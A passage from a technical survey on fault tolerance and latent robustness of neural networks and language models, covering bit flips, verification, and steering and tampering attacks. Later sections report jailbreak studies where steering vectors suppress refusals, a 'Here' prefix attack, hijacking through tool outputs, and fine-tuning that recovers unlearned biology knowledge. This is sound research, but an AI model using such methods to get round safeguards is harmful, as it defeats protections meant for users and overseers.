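Errors in the early and middle blocks often faded before they reached the output. Phi's accuracy on ARC was between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent for faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and about 80.3 per cent for faults in the last three. The other models also did worse when the fault was in the last three or four blocks. Huang and colleagues call this fading "self-correction" and attribute it to the nonlinear functions and residual connections. Faults in the last blocks pass through too few layers to be corrected this way.

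Normalization can limit an enormous error but can't undo it. Suppose a stream of 768 numbers has an RMS size of 1 and one number becomes 32,768. Dividing by the new RMS size reduces that number to about 28, but also shrinks the other 767 to less than a thousandth of their usual size. Those 767 numbers then have almost no effect on what the next block reads at that position. This fits the finding that models recover from most flips but not from those in the top exponent bit.

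Within the last block, the layer most vulnerable to faults was the one that compresses the feed-forward network's activations back to the width of the residual stream. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy to 76.8 per cent for Phi, 72.1 per cent for DeepSeek and 74.6 per cent for Gemma. The layer that expands the stream was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues conclude that expanding the dimension dilutes errors and reducing it concentrates them. But they compared these layers only in the last block, where the compressing layer is also the last to write to the stream, so its position could explain much of the difference.

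Chai and colleagues found a less regular pattern across layers. They tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters by flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions read. In Llama 3.2 3B the first layer was the most fragile, while GPT-2 large had fragile layers near the start, in the middle and towards the end. In every model, the component that converts the residual stream into token scores was the most vulnerable and normalization was the least. So the evidence supports protecting the output end of the network, but not leaving the early layers unprotected.

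Their experiments also include failures that flipping a bit in a finished activation can't reproduce. In 21.7 per cent of runs, a single fault caused a crash or a different output, and many of these were crashes caused by invalid memory addresses. Of 200 silent errors they examined, 89 per cent came from wrong numbers and 11 per cent from wrong addresses, for example when the GPU wrote a correct value to the wrong place. In one of the numerical cases, a flip turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

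The expected number of bit flips depends on the hardware. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit for data-centre memory with error correction, and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the chip. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so these rates imply from about a tenth of a flip to more than 1,000. In the paper's experiments, most of the corrupted answers at low rates were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, the models increasingly produced meaningless tokens, which makes heavy corruption easier to notice than a single fault.

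### Faults in agents

An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, so a later call can correct an earlier mistake or act on it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (October 2026), Rubey, Coalson and colleagues flipped two bits in one random weight and left the fault in place for the whole run. They chose two flips because the error correction in modern GPUs can repair a single flip. They compared more than 4,300 of these runs with more than 2,400 fault-free runs on 218 tasks, using three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters.

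In a test with several rounds of tool use, Qwen3.6-27B made a malformed tool call in 11.0 per cent of the faulty runs, but recovered and completed the task in 24.4 per cent of those. It either detected that its action had changed nothing or compared the call with the tool's specification and rewrote it. In 11.3 per cent of faulty runs, it repeated a single token until it reached the length limit, and it never recovered from this.

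The newer Qwen3.8-27B made malformed calls in 61.4 per cent of its faulty runs. The fault is unlikely to have caused all of these, since the model got stuck repeating a token in only 1.3 per cent of runs. The model probably makes many of the same mistakes on sound hardware, so its recovery rate of 25.9 per cent is hard to interpret.

Faults also made outputs longer. On smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, while its average output length rose by 51 per cent. Across all three benchmarks the increase was 38 per cent, nearly all of it from runs that got stuck repeating a token. A length limit or a check for repetition could catch those runs. Rubey and colleagues also found valid actions with the wrong content, including an unjustified change to a transaction and a report sent to the wrong recipient, which are harder to catch.

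On average, faults barely changed how often hidden instructions in a tool's output hijacked the agents. The attacks' success rate went from 32.7 to 32.5 per cent for Qwen3.6 and changed by less than two percentage points for the other models. But when Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused a hijacking and repeated it across the whole benchmark, the success rate rose from 31 to 43 per cent overall, and from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent's ordinary performance did not suffer, so a test of usefulness would not have revealed the problem. They selected this fault because it was harmful, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

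In one test, faults raised Qwen3.6's rate of harmful decisions from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent but slightly lowered the rates of the other two models. Rubey and colleagues say that separating such effects from ordinary variation between runs will require more rigorous statistics.

### How many neurons can fail

These experiments sample a tiny share of the possible faults. A proof can cover all of them if it limits how many neurons fail and what they can send. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, start with a network that has one hidden layer and computes

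F(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each neuron's output yᵢ is between 0 and 1. If the network's output is always within ε′ of the correct value and the application can tolerate an error of ε, the spare error is ε − ε′.

If k neurons fall silent and send 0, the output loses the terms wᵢyᵢ for those neurons. No term is larger than w, the largest output weight in absolute value, so the total error is at most ε′ + kw. This stays within ε as long as

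k ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

For example, if the application allows an error of 0.10 and the network's own error is at most 0.02, faults can add an error of up to 0.08. If the largest weight is 0.01, any eight neurons can output zero without the total error exceeding 0.10. For every input, the perturbation set contains every way of replacing at most eight entries of the activation with zero.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that the bound is tight in the worst case. A ninth failure can break the limit if all nine neurons have the largest weight, all send values near 1, and the network's own error is at its maximum in the same direction. A particular network may tolerate far more failures. If one weight is 0.01 and all the others are 0.001, adding up the actual weights, largest first, instead of counting each as 0.01 shows that 71 neurons can stop sending values.

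A neuron that sends wrong values is much more dangerous than a silent one. If the values are unbounded, no network of this kind tolerates even one such neuron, because a large enough value multiplied by any nonzero weight exceeds the spare error. With a weight of 0.01, a neuron that sends 32,768 instead of 0.5 shifts the output by about 328.

The proof therefore needs a cap, C, on how much a fault can change a neuron's output. Then k faulty neurons shift the network's output by at most kCw, and the network tolerates (ε − ε′) / (Cw) of them, rounded down. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest absolute value a faulty neuron can send. That slightly understates the change if the value can be negative, because a neuron that sends −C instead of 1 is wrong by C + 1.

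With more layers, the errors spread. Suppose f₁ neurons fail in the first hidden layer and f₂ in the second. Each healthy neuron in the second layer receives errors from up to f₁ neurons, multiplied by weights of at most w₂. Its activation function, which has Lipschitz constant K, then multiplies the total error by at most K. If the second layer has N₂ neurons, the shift in the output is at most

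C · w · [f₂ + f₁ · K · w₂ · (N₂ − f₂)]

If C = 1, w = 0.01, K = 0.25, w₂ = 0.1 and N₂ = 100, a failure in the second layer counts as an error of 0.01, and a failure in the first counts as an error of up to 0.025. The spare error of 0.08 therefore covers eight failures in the second layer or three in the first.

Every further layer of this kind multiplies the bound by 2.5. With ten more layers, the bound for one failure in the first layer is about 238, although the output can't exceed 1. Multiplying Lipschitz constants generally produces loose bounds like this. The proof also assumes that all the other neurons and weights work correctly and that each layer applies a fixed sum followed by a fixed function. Attention doesn't meet the second assumption because its weights depend on the activations, so the theorem doesn't cover transformers.

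ReLU neurons have no maximum output, so even when failed neurons only go silent, one has to find an output limit for each layer of the particular network. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, put such a limit into the formula and replace the largest weights with average ones to estimate typical damage. To show why testing alone isn't enough, they use the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to lose 50, and one would have to test each of them on every input.

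### When failures are random

Hardware faults rarely hit the worst possible combination of neurons. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, therefore assume that each neuron falls silent independently with a small probability p. They call a network (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that the faults raise its loss by ε or more is at most δ. Computing the average damage exactly is NP-hard. They approximate its mean and variance from derivatives, which takes about as long as one run of the network, and then apply Chebyshev's inequality:

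δ = variance / (ε − mean)²

Here ε is the allowed increase. The same calculation works for a shift in the output. For example, take 100 neurons that all send 1 and have weights of 0.01, with p = 0.001 and an allowed shift of 0.08. The mean shift is 0.001 and the variance is about 0.00001, so the formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.16 per cent. In this simple case one can also calculate the exact probability that nine or more neurons fail, which is about 2 in 10¹⁵. Chebyshev's inequality is so loose because it uses only the mean and variance.

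Running several copies of the network and taking the median output gives a much stronger guarantee. If the copies fail independently, each with a probability below one third, the probability that the median is wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. In a test on handwritten digits, El-Mhamdi and colleagues needed 20 copies for a target failure probability of 10⁻⁵.

The approximation requires rare faults, at least about 100 neurons per layer, and a smooth network in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things. Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness condition because ReLU has a kink at zero. The theory also covers only faults that make a neuron output zero, so it doesn't apply to a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768.

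### Clipping activations to a known range

The worst-case proof needs a cap on activation values, which engineers can add to the network. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) did this with a tool called Ranger, described in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. They ran each network on training data, recorded the largest value in each selected layer, and inserted an operation that replaces any larger value with that maximum.

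The tests of clipping covered eight networks for image classification and driving, with at most one fault per run. Clipping reduced the share of faults that silently changed the output from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent in the classifiers and from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent in the driving networks. In one driving example, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, but with clipping the angle was 156.91 degrees. Clipping did not reduce the networks' accuracy and added about 0.5 per cent to the computation.

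Clipping guarantees only that the operation's output lies in the permitted range. If that range is 0 to 10, clipping turns 32,768 into 10, which is still 9.5 too high when the correct value was 0.5. In the single-layer example with a weight of 0.01, the shift falls from 328 to 0.095, which still exceeds the spare error of 0.08. With a range of 0 to 8, C is 8 and the theorem guarantees that the network tolerates one faulty neuron. Chen and colleagues rely on the observation that networks usually tolerate moderate errors, and don't calculate such a bound.

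Clipping does not change a wrong value that is already inside the range. It can also let NaN through if the program uses ordinary comparisons, because NaN is neither above nor below any limit. An error introduced after clipping can grow before it reaches the next limit.

The limit comes from data, so activations on a new input may exceed it without a fault. This happened in 5 of 50,000 cases with the image classifier VGG16. Transformers may be harder to clip because some of their normal activations are very large, up to 148,480 in the ordinary transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained. A single limit at that value for the whole model would let a faulty value of 32,768 through, so each layer, and perhaps each neuron, would need its own limit.

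### Detecting errors with checksums

Checksums can detect a wrong value even if it lies in the normal range. Most of the computation in a language model consists of matrix products Y = AW, where A holds the activations and W the weights. To check a product, the program adds up the rows of A to get one total per column, multiplies these totals by W, and compares the result with the column totals of Y. In exact arithmetic, the two match if the product is correct.

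Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). The product Y = AW has the rows (3, 4) and (7, 8), with column totals (10, 12). The column totals of A are (4, 6), and multiplying them by W also gives (10, 12). If a flip changes the 4 in Y to 5, the second total becomes 13 and the program detects an error. The mismatch shows the column but not the row, so the program has to repeat the calculation or use a second checksum to correct the value.

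The check always detects a single wrong entry in Y if the arithmetic is exact and the checksum calculation has no faults. Two errors in the same column can cancel and go undetected. Real programs also round, so the check has to ignore mismatches below some threshold, and it misses errors smaller than that. It doesn't cover softmax, normalization or other operations outside the matrix product.

It also misses a weight that was already wrong before the calculation. If the 2 in W flips to 3, the second column of Y becomes 6 and 12, with a total of 18. The expected total is now 6 × 3, which is also 18. Detecting this would require a separate checksum of the weights, computed when they were known to be correct. The same problem arises if the activations in A are already wrong.

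Huang and colleagues propose checking only the matrix products that keep or reduce the number of dimensions, since these were the most vulnerable to faults in their tests. On four tasks, this prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss from faults. The protected layers account for 31 to 32 per cent of the matrix computation, which they use to estimate how much extra computation the checks need relative to checking everything. These results come from tests with randomly placed faults, so they don't extend the exact guarantee to the layers without a checksum.

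They also tested generating the first token twice and starting again if the two copies differ. This caught 82 per cent of the harmful faults in the prompt and first-token stages and delayed the first token by 3.4 per cent. It can miss faults that corrupt the stored context, because both copies are generated from the same context.

Another proposal, using 8-bit integers in the vulnerable compressing layers, is harder to justify. It raised Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 79.4 to 81.7 per cent when a fault hit the first token, but lowered it from 84.0 to 82.9 per cent when there was no fault. By these figures, it improves average accuracy only if faults hit the first token in more than about 30 per cent of answers.

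### Verifying networks against bit flips

Robustness to bit flips is easier to prove when weights are stored as integers, because each flip causes a limited change. A quantized network stores each weight as an integer and multiplies it by a step size. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the sign bit causes the largest change, 128, for example from 85 to −43. The step size is the layer's largest weight divided by 127, so a single flip changes a weight by at most about 1.01 times that largest weight.

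Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, use this in a program called BFAVerifier. The program tries to prove that a network keeps its label for every input in a chosen region when any single parameter has up to a set number of bits flipped (one, two or four). They focus on deliberate attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads neighbouring rows of memory so often that bits flip, but the proof also covers accidental flips within the same limit.

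In one example, a 4-bit weight is stored as −1 with a step size of 1/7, so its value is about −0.14. Flipping one bit can change the integer to 7, −5, −3 or −2. The program replaces the weight with a range containing all the possible values, here from −0.71 to 1. If the weight multiplies an activation of 1, the score for its class lies in the same range. The other class has a score of 0, so the label can change. Flipping the sign bit does change it.

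In a larger network, the program carries these ranges forward with linear bounds like those in CROWN. It handles positive and negative weights separately and splits a range in half if the bounds are too loose. If it still cannot prove some parameters safe, it encodes the network and the possible flips, without approximation, as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver then finds a harmful flip or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time.

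For ReLU networks with 30 to 250 hidden neurons that read handwritten digits, BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 tasks. Many of the networks turned out to be vulnerable. These are the results for 8-bit weights, one flipped bit and 20 unchanged images per network:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Proved safe | Harmful flip found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
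| 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

Over 99 per cent of the parameters in each of these networks were safe, but one vulnerable parameter is enough to break the guarantee. The results for aircraft collision avoidance were similar. Zhang and colleagues report that, for networks with 300 hidden neurons, the program solved 147 of 165 tasks, proving safety in only 14 and finding a harmful flip in 133. The list of unproven parameters is still useful, because engineers can protect those few and leave the rest alone.

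The exact step gets slow as networks grow. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program proved 316 of 360 tasks, found harmful flips in 10 and ran out of time on 34. The experiments included networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons and six million parameters. But in the main comparison of range methods, Zhang and colleagues checked only a random sample of the parameters in each layer, which can't prove that a whole network is safe.

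The proofs cover faults in stored weights and biases, but not bit flips in activations, which these networks compute in floating point, or faults in two parameters at once. Zhang and colleagues leave networks with floating-point weights for future work, because one flip can change a weight from 0.078 to more than 10³⁷, which makes the range of possible values too wide to prove much.

Language models are also far too large for the range analysis, which took about 12 minutes on a single image for networks with 110,000 to 130,000 parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a quantized model with seven billion parameters would need more than a year for one prompt. Each check would also take longer on the larger model, and the ranges would have to pass through attention, where the known bounds are loose.

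## Whether latent robustness predicts robustness to inputs

Most attackers can only change a model's input and can't flip bits or add steering vectors. Latent robustness could still matter against them. A certified latent radius might imply a certified radius for inputs. How well several models resist latent attacks might predict which of them will best resist input attacks. Training against latent perturbations might also make a model more robust to changed inputs. None of these claims implies the others, so each needs its own evidence.

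### Carrying a latent radius back to the input

Suppose the encoder f stretches distances by at most K, and the remainder g keeps its label for every latent perturbation shorter than R. If someone changes the input x by δ, the activation moves by at most K‖δ‖. When ‖δ‖ is less than R/K, the new activation is still within R of the old one, so the label stays the same:

certified input radius = R / K

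In the toy network with h = (3, 1), R is 1.41. If an encoder with K = 50 produces this activation, the input radius is 1.41/50, or about 0.028. K can be a local bound that holds only for inputs within that distance of x. It must also match the norms of the two guarantees. If the latent guarantee uses the Euclidean norm and the input guarantee uses the L∞ norm, K is the largest Euclidean change in h per unit of L∞ change in x.

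Dividing R by K gains nothing if R comes from the margin formula, m/(√2 · L). The result, m/(√2 · L · K), is the same bound as multiplying the sensitivities of the two halves, L and K, from the start. The division helps when another method, such as linear relaxation or randomized smoothing, gives a larger R. With smoothing, the input guarantee applies to the smoothed network, which adds noise at the hidden layer and takes a majority vote over the resulting predictions.

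The certified input radius can also be far too small, because the latent ball contains directions in which changes to the input hardly move h. If the encoder stretches the direction (1, 1) by 50 and leaves (−1, 1) unchanged, K is 50 and the certified radius is 0.028. But moving h along (1, 1) raises both scores equally, so only movement along (−1, 1) can change which score is higher, and the true input radius is 1.41.

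Conversely, a certified input radius r guarantees a latent radius R only if every activation within R of h comes from an input within r of x. An encoder that only rotates its input meets this condition with R = r. An encoder with more output dimensions than input dimensions can't meet it, because its outputs fill only a lower-dimensional surface in the larger space.

### Why an edited text can leave the ball

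Text has no arbitrarily small changes, so R/K is of little use there. The condition for text is that every permitted edit x′ lands inside the latent ball:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < R

If only a few edits are permitted, one can run the whole model on each and look at the output, without a latent certificate. A certificate saves work only if one can bound how far h moves without listing the edits. If ten words of a prompt have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. Inserted words are a further problem when h contains a vector for every token position, because the longer text has extra vectors that the original ball doesn't include.

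The more serious problem is that changing the input can move activations farther than the guarantee covers. Replacing a word replaces the whole embedding at its position, and attention then carries the difference to every later position. For example, nearly all the new adversarial film reviews that Hsu and colleagues tested fell far outside the certified balls.

Later layers allow a larger R, but edits also move the activation further there. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with different instructions and compared the activations at the last prompt token. The distance between activations was very roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the activation's length in early layers and 30 to 100 per cent near the output (squared relative distances of 0.0001 to 0.01 and 0.1 to 1). These figures are for instructions that ask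 about different things, such as the topic of a story and its emotion. The distance also grew with depth for pairs of instructions that differ in one word, such as asking whether a text expresses joy or sadness.

The output of the remainder g should change when the question changes but stay the same when, for example, a synonym replaces a word, even when both edits move h the same distance. A ball around h can't separate the two movements, because it extends equally far in every direction.

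### Activations that no input produces

A model can be robust at every input and still have a tiny latent radius. Suppose the input is a single number x and the encoder returns h = (x + 0.01, x), with the two entries serving as class scores. The first class wins for every input, so the input radius is infinite. But a latent perturbation of length just over 0.007 in the direction (−1, 1) is enough to make the second class win, because it moves h to an activation that the encoder never produces.

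Language models have an enormous number of possible activations that no prompt produces, since each prompt produces only one activation at a given layer and position. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) call these unreachable regions "dead space" in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*.

Early evidence of this mismatch came from image classifiers. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the hidden layers of classifiers that had been adversarially trained against pixel attacks. They limited the change to each activation in proportion to the largest change that pixel attacks caused at that layer. On all their datasets, accuracy was lower under the latent attack than under the pixel attack at most layers they tested. The layers closest to the output were somewhat more robust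 than those in the middle.

Part of this fragility comes from how the limit on the latent attack is set. Suppose a pixel attack changes one of 1,000 latent entries by 1 and all the others by 0.1. The Euclidean length of this change is about 3.3. If the limit for every entry is 1, the latent attack can change all of them by 1, for a length of about 31.6. The latent attack can therefore be much longer than any change the pixel attack produced, and it can also go in directions that no image produces.

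Kumari and colleagues also tried to use the latent weakness to attack images. They searched for a harmful latent perturbation and then for a small change to the pixels that would produce the same activation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.46 per cent under this attack and 47.41 per cent under an ordinary pixel attack. On handwritten digits the new attack was slightly stronger, with accuracy at 90.78 per cent compared with 92.52 per cent under the pixel attack. If small pixel changes could produce most of the harmful latent perturbations, the new attack should have reduced accuracy much more than the ordinary one.

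### Can a prompt match a steered activation?

Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation in a language model as steering does. They build on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation.

The argument treats the weights as random. For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the ordinary activation of the other is a function of the weights. For the transformers in question, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights for which the distance isn't zero.

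For example, suppose a single weight θ gives one prompt the activation θ and another the activation θ², and steering adds 1 to the first. The steered activation θ + 1 equals θ² only if θ is about 1.62 or −0.62. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling either value exactly.

The theorem covers steering vectors made from the difference between two average activations, and it needs several assumptions:

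- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.
- The feed-forward layers use smooth functions such as GELU. ReLU doesn't qualify.
- Each set of contrasting prompts has at least two members. With one in each set, adding the vector to the activation of the second prompt would reproduce that of the first.
- The prompts differ in length, and no token position holds the same token in all the prompts of a set.
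- The arithmetic is exact.

Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets of prompts meet the fourth condition, but chat models break it because their templates put the same marker at the start of every prompt. The proof probably needs only a weaker version of the condition, though. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding, but a version of one model with 4-bit weights behaved the same way in their experiments. Under a further theorem, a vector chosen to match another prompt at one position almost surely fails to match it at the next.

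The experiments used small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters. One steering vector suppressed refusals and another induced an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. An inversion algorithm tried to rebuild each prompt from its activations, one token at a time, by running every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one that matched. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

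That failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one token affects the activation at the first position, so Llama can produce only about 128,000 different activations there, one per vocabulary entry. The last position of a 20-token prompt has around 10¹⁰² possible activations, but the algorithm never reached that position. It also required a match at every position, though a prompt can cause the same behavior without one.

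Mishra and colleagues then put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In another test, the prompt contained a steered answer and the model copied it word for word, but the activations still didn't match. The paper presents these results as support for the theorem, and they also show that a prompt can cause the same behavior as steering without matching the activations.

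### Whether a near match is enough

The theorem rules out only exact equality between a steered activation and one that a prompt produces. It applies even to a random steering vector too short to affect the output. A prompt can produce the same behavior without an exact match if its activation is close enough to the steered one.

If the remainder gives the same output for every activation within a distance ρ of h + αv, then any prompt whose activation lies in that ball has the same effect as steering at that step. Suppose steering moves the toy activation from (3, 1) to (1, 3), where the second class wins. A prompt with the activation (1.1, 2.8) doesn't match exactly, but the second class wins there too. To reproduce a longer answer, a prompt would need a near match for each new token, including at the earlier positions that attention reads. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future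 work.

Other experiments suggest that near matches can be good enough. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained steering methods to imitate the activations that a prompt produces. Their best method adds a vector at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. They measured its error as the distance between its effect on the activations and the prompt's effect, divided by the size of the prompt's effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.2-3B to flatter the user, the error from layer 10 onwards was lower than the difference between two differently worded prompts for the same behavior.

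The imitation also worked on the outputs. At the same level of coherence, a judge model scored the steered models' answers 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 for how strongly they showed three traits, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. So steered activations can lie very close to reachable ones, but Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method to keep them close. Ordinary steering at a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer, which means the steered activations were further from the prompt's activations than unsteered ones were. The error fell below 1 in later layers.

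Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested approximate copies more directly by fitting a map from a model's activations under one instruction to its activations under another. On new texts and images, they gave the model the first instruction and replaced its last prompt activation at one layer with the mapped version. Even a map that only added a fixed vector made the model carry out the second instruction fairly often. More flexible maps came closer to the accuracy of the real second prompt, though none reproduced its activations exactly.

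The same behavior can also come from different activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, but all of them shifted the model towards the intended answers on average, and no type of prompt was consistently better than the others.

Mishra and colleagues are therefore right to warn that a successful steering attack doesn't prove that a jailbreak prompt exists, but their theorem doesn't rule one out. In their comparison on 572 harmful requests, a simple attack that made the answer begin with the word "Here" worked almost as well as steering on most models. On six ordinary models, it succeeded on 77 to 99.7 per cent of requests, compared with 98 to 100 per cent for steering.

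The seventh model, a version of Llama 3 8B after latent adversarial training, was different. The "Here" attack never worked on it, but steering succeeded on 91 per cent of requests. These rates count any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, even if it is incoherent. The contrast is still large enough to show that a model can resist a text attack and be vulnerable to steering.

### Predicting which models resist input attacks

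Latent attacks could be useful without any bound if the models that resist them also tend to resist text attacks. Fort's comparison of text and activation attacks can't test this because it covers only one model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a much larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

They took Llama 3 8B Instruct and applied eight methods for unlearning dangerous biology knowledge. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five text attacks and six forms of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed activations, one at the embedding and one at layer 5. The others removed 15 per cent of the weights or briefly fine-tuned the model on either harmless or biology texts. Each attack had to work for all questions at once, so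 that it would recover knowledge instead of dictating particular answers.

Across the 65 models, the success of both activation attacks correlated with the success of the best text attack. The same was true of removing weights and of fine-tuning on harmless text. However, 64 of the models are checkpoints from only eight training runs, so they are far from independent. Che and colleagues note this and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

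The study also used a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see. Correlations with this attack were weaker, and remained clear only for harmless fine-tuning and removing weights. This attack is a better test of how well tampering predicts an unknown attack, and on this test the activation attacks predict less than the main results suggest.

Fine-tuning was more useful as a cautious estimate. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the private attack on 60. The exceptions show that this is an observed pattern, not a bound. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the result also provides little information about a latent radius.

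The table shows each method's accuracy on the biology questions, using the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
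| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The two rankings are almost unrelated for the eight unlearned models in the table, with a rank correlation of about −0.16 between the last two columns. Gradient difference looks best against text attacks but second worst against tampering. TAR is the only method that withstood tampering well, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluent text. So the correlations that Che and colleagues found for particular attacks across all checkpoints don't show that one worst-case ranking can replace the other.

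When Che and colleagues predicted the worst text attack from four other attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 with text attacks alone to 0.83 with tampering attacks included. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of the average text attack. Text attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so using more of them is the better way to predict the average.

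A smaller experiment tested jailbreaks on nine versions of the same Llama model. The results of tampering showed no clear correlation with those of the five text attacks. They did correlate with the results of a private attack that spreads over several turns of conversation, but nine models are too few for a firm conclusion.

Another difficulty is that we can't rank models by a latent attack's success rate if the attack almost always succeeds. In the comparison by Mishra and colleagues, steering broke all seven models at least 91 per cent of the time, while the text attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 99.7 per cent. A useful comparison would need the models' attack radii instead.

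Sun and colleagues propose a predictor that can be computed without running an attack. For each pair of examples, they divide the difference in the model's loss by the distance between the two activations at a chosen layer. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.8 and the activations are 3 apart, the result is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The average over pairs measures how abruptly the loss changes as the layer's activations change. If the average is below ε, they call the model knowledge continuous at level ε. Dead space doesn't affect the average because it uses only activations of real examples.

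On a film-review task, this average explained 35 per cent of the variation between language models (a correlation of about 0.59) in the success rate of TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms. Adding the models' size and family raised the share to 48 per cent. The measure could therefore help decide which models to test first, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The paper also derives a less convincing certificate. In its simplest form, it guarantees that among examples whose activations lie within δ of a chosen example's, at most a share εδ/η have losses that differ from its own by more than η. This fails when few examples lie near the chosen one. Suppose 99 per cent of examples share one activation and have a loss of 0, while 1 per cent sit 100 away and have a loss of 1. The average ε is then at most about 0.01. Suppose also that the chosen example is a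 rare one with a loss of 0 that lies 0.5 from the smaller group. With δ = 1 and η = 0.5, the formula allows at most 2 per cent of its neighbours to have losses that differ from its own by more than 0.5, but nearly all of them do. Most pairs in the average are far apart, so it doesn't show how much losses differ between nearby examples.

Sun and colleagues also translate their result to input space by multiplying it by the Lipschitz constants of the encoder's layers. This is the same step as dividing R by K, but their result is an average over pairs of existing examples. Such an average can't guarantee that the label stays the same under every small change to an input, since an attacker's modified input is usually not in the data.

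### Training against one and testing the other

The best evidence for a practical connection comes from training. After finding that hidden layers were fragile, Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned their robust classifiers for one to five more passes through the data. One version continued with adversarial training on pixels, another added random noise to a hidden layer, and a third combined pixel attacks with worst-case perturbations of a hidden layer. They then attacked the pixels with a 100-step gradient search:

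| Dataset | Pixel training only | With random latent noise | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| House numbers | 53.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.0% | 17.3% | 20.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

The table shows accuracy under attack. Training on latent attacks improved it on every dataset, by four to seven percentage points except on the digits, where the gain was smaller because there was little room for improvement. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than one point, apart from a drop of two points on Restricted ImageNet. Random noise made little difference, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. The table reports the best layer for each dataset, which probably makes the gains look slightly larger than they would with a layer chosen in advance.

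The jailbreak results of Sheshadri and colleagues also favour latent training for language models, but most of the improvement came from perturbing the embeddings. Che and colleagues found no such benefit for unlearning on Llama 3. Attacks raised the accuracy of RMU with LAT about as much as that of RMU alone (7 and 8 points for text attacks, 32 and 31 for tampering), and the version with LAT had forgotten less before the attacks. This differs from the earlier result on Zephyr-7B, so the benefit may depend on the model or the training settings.

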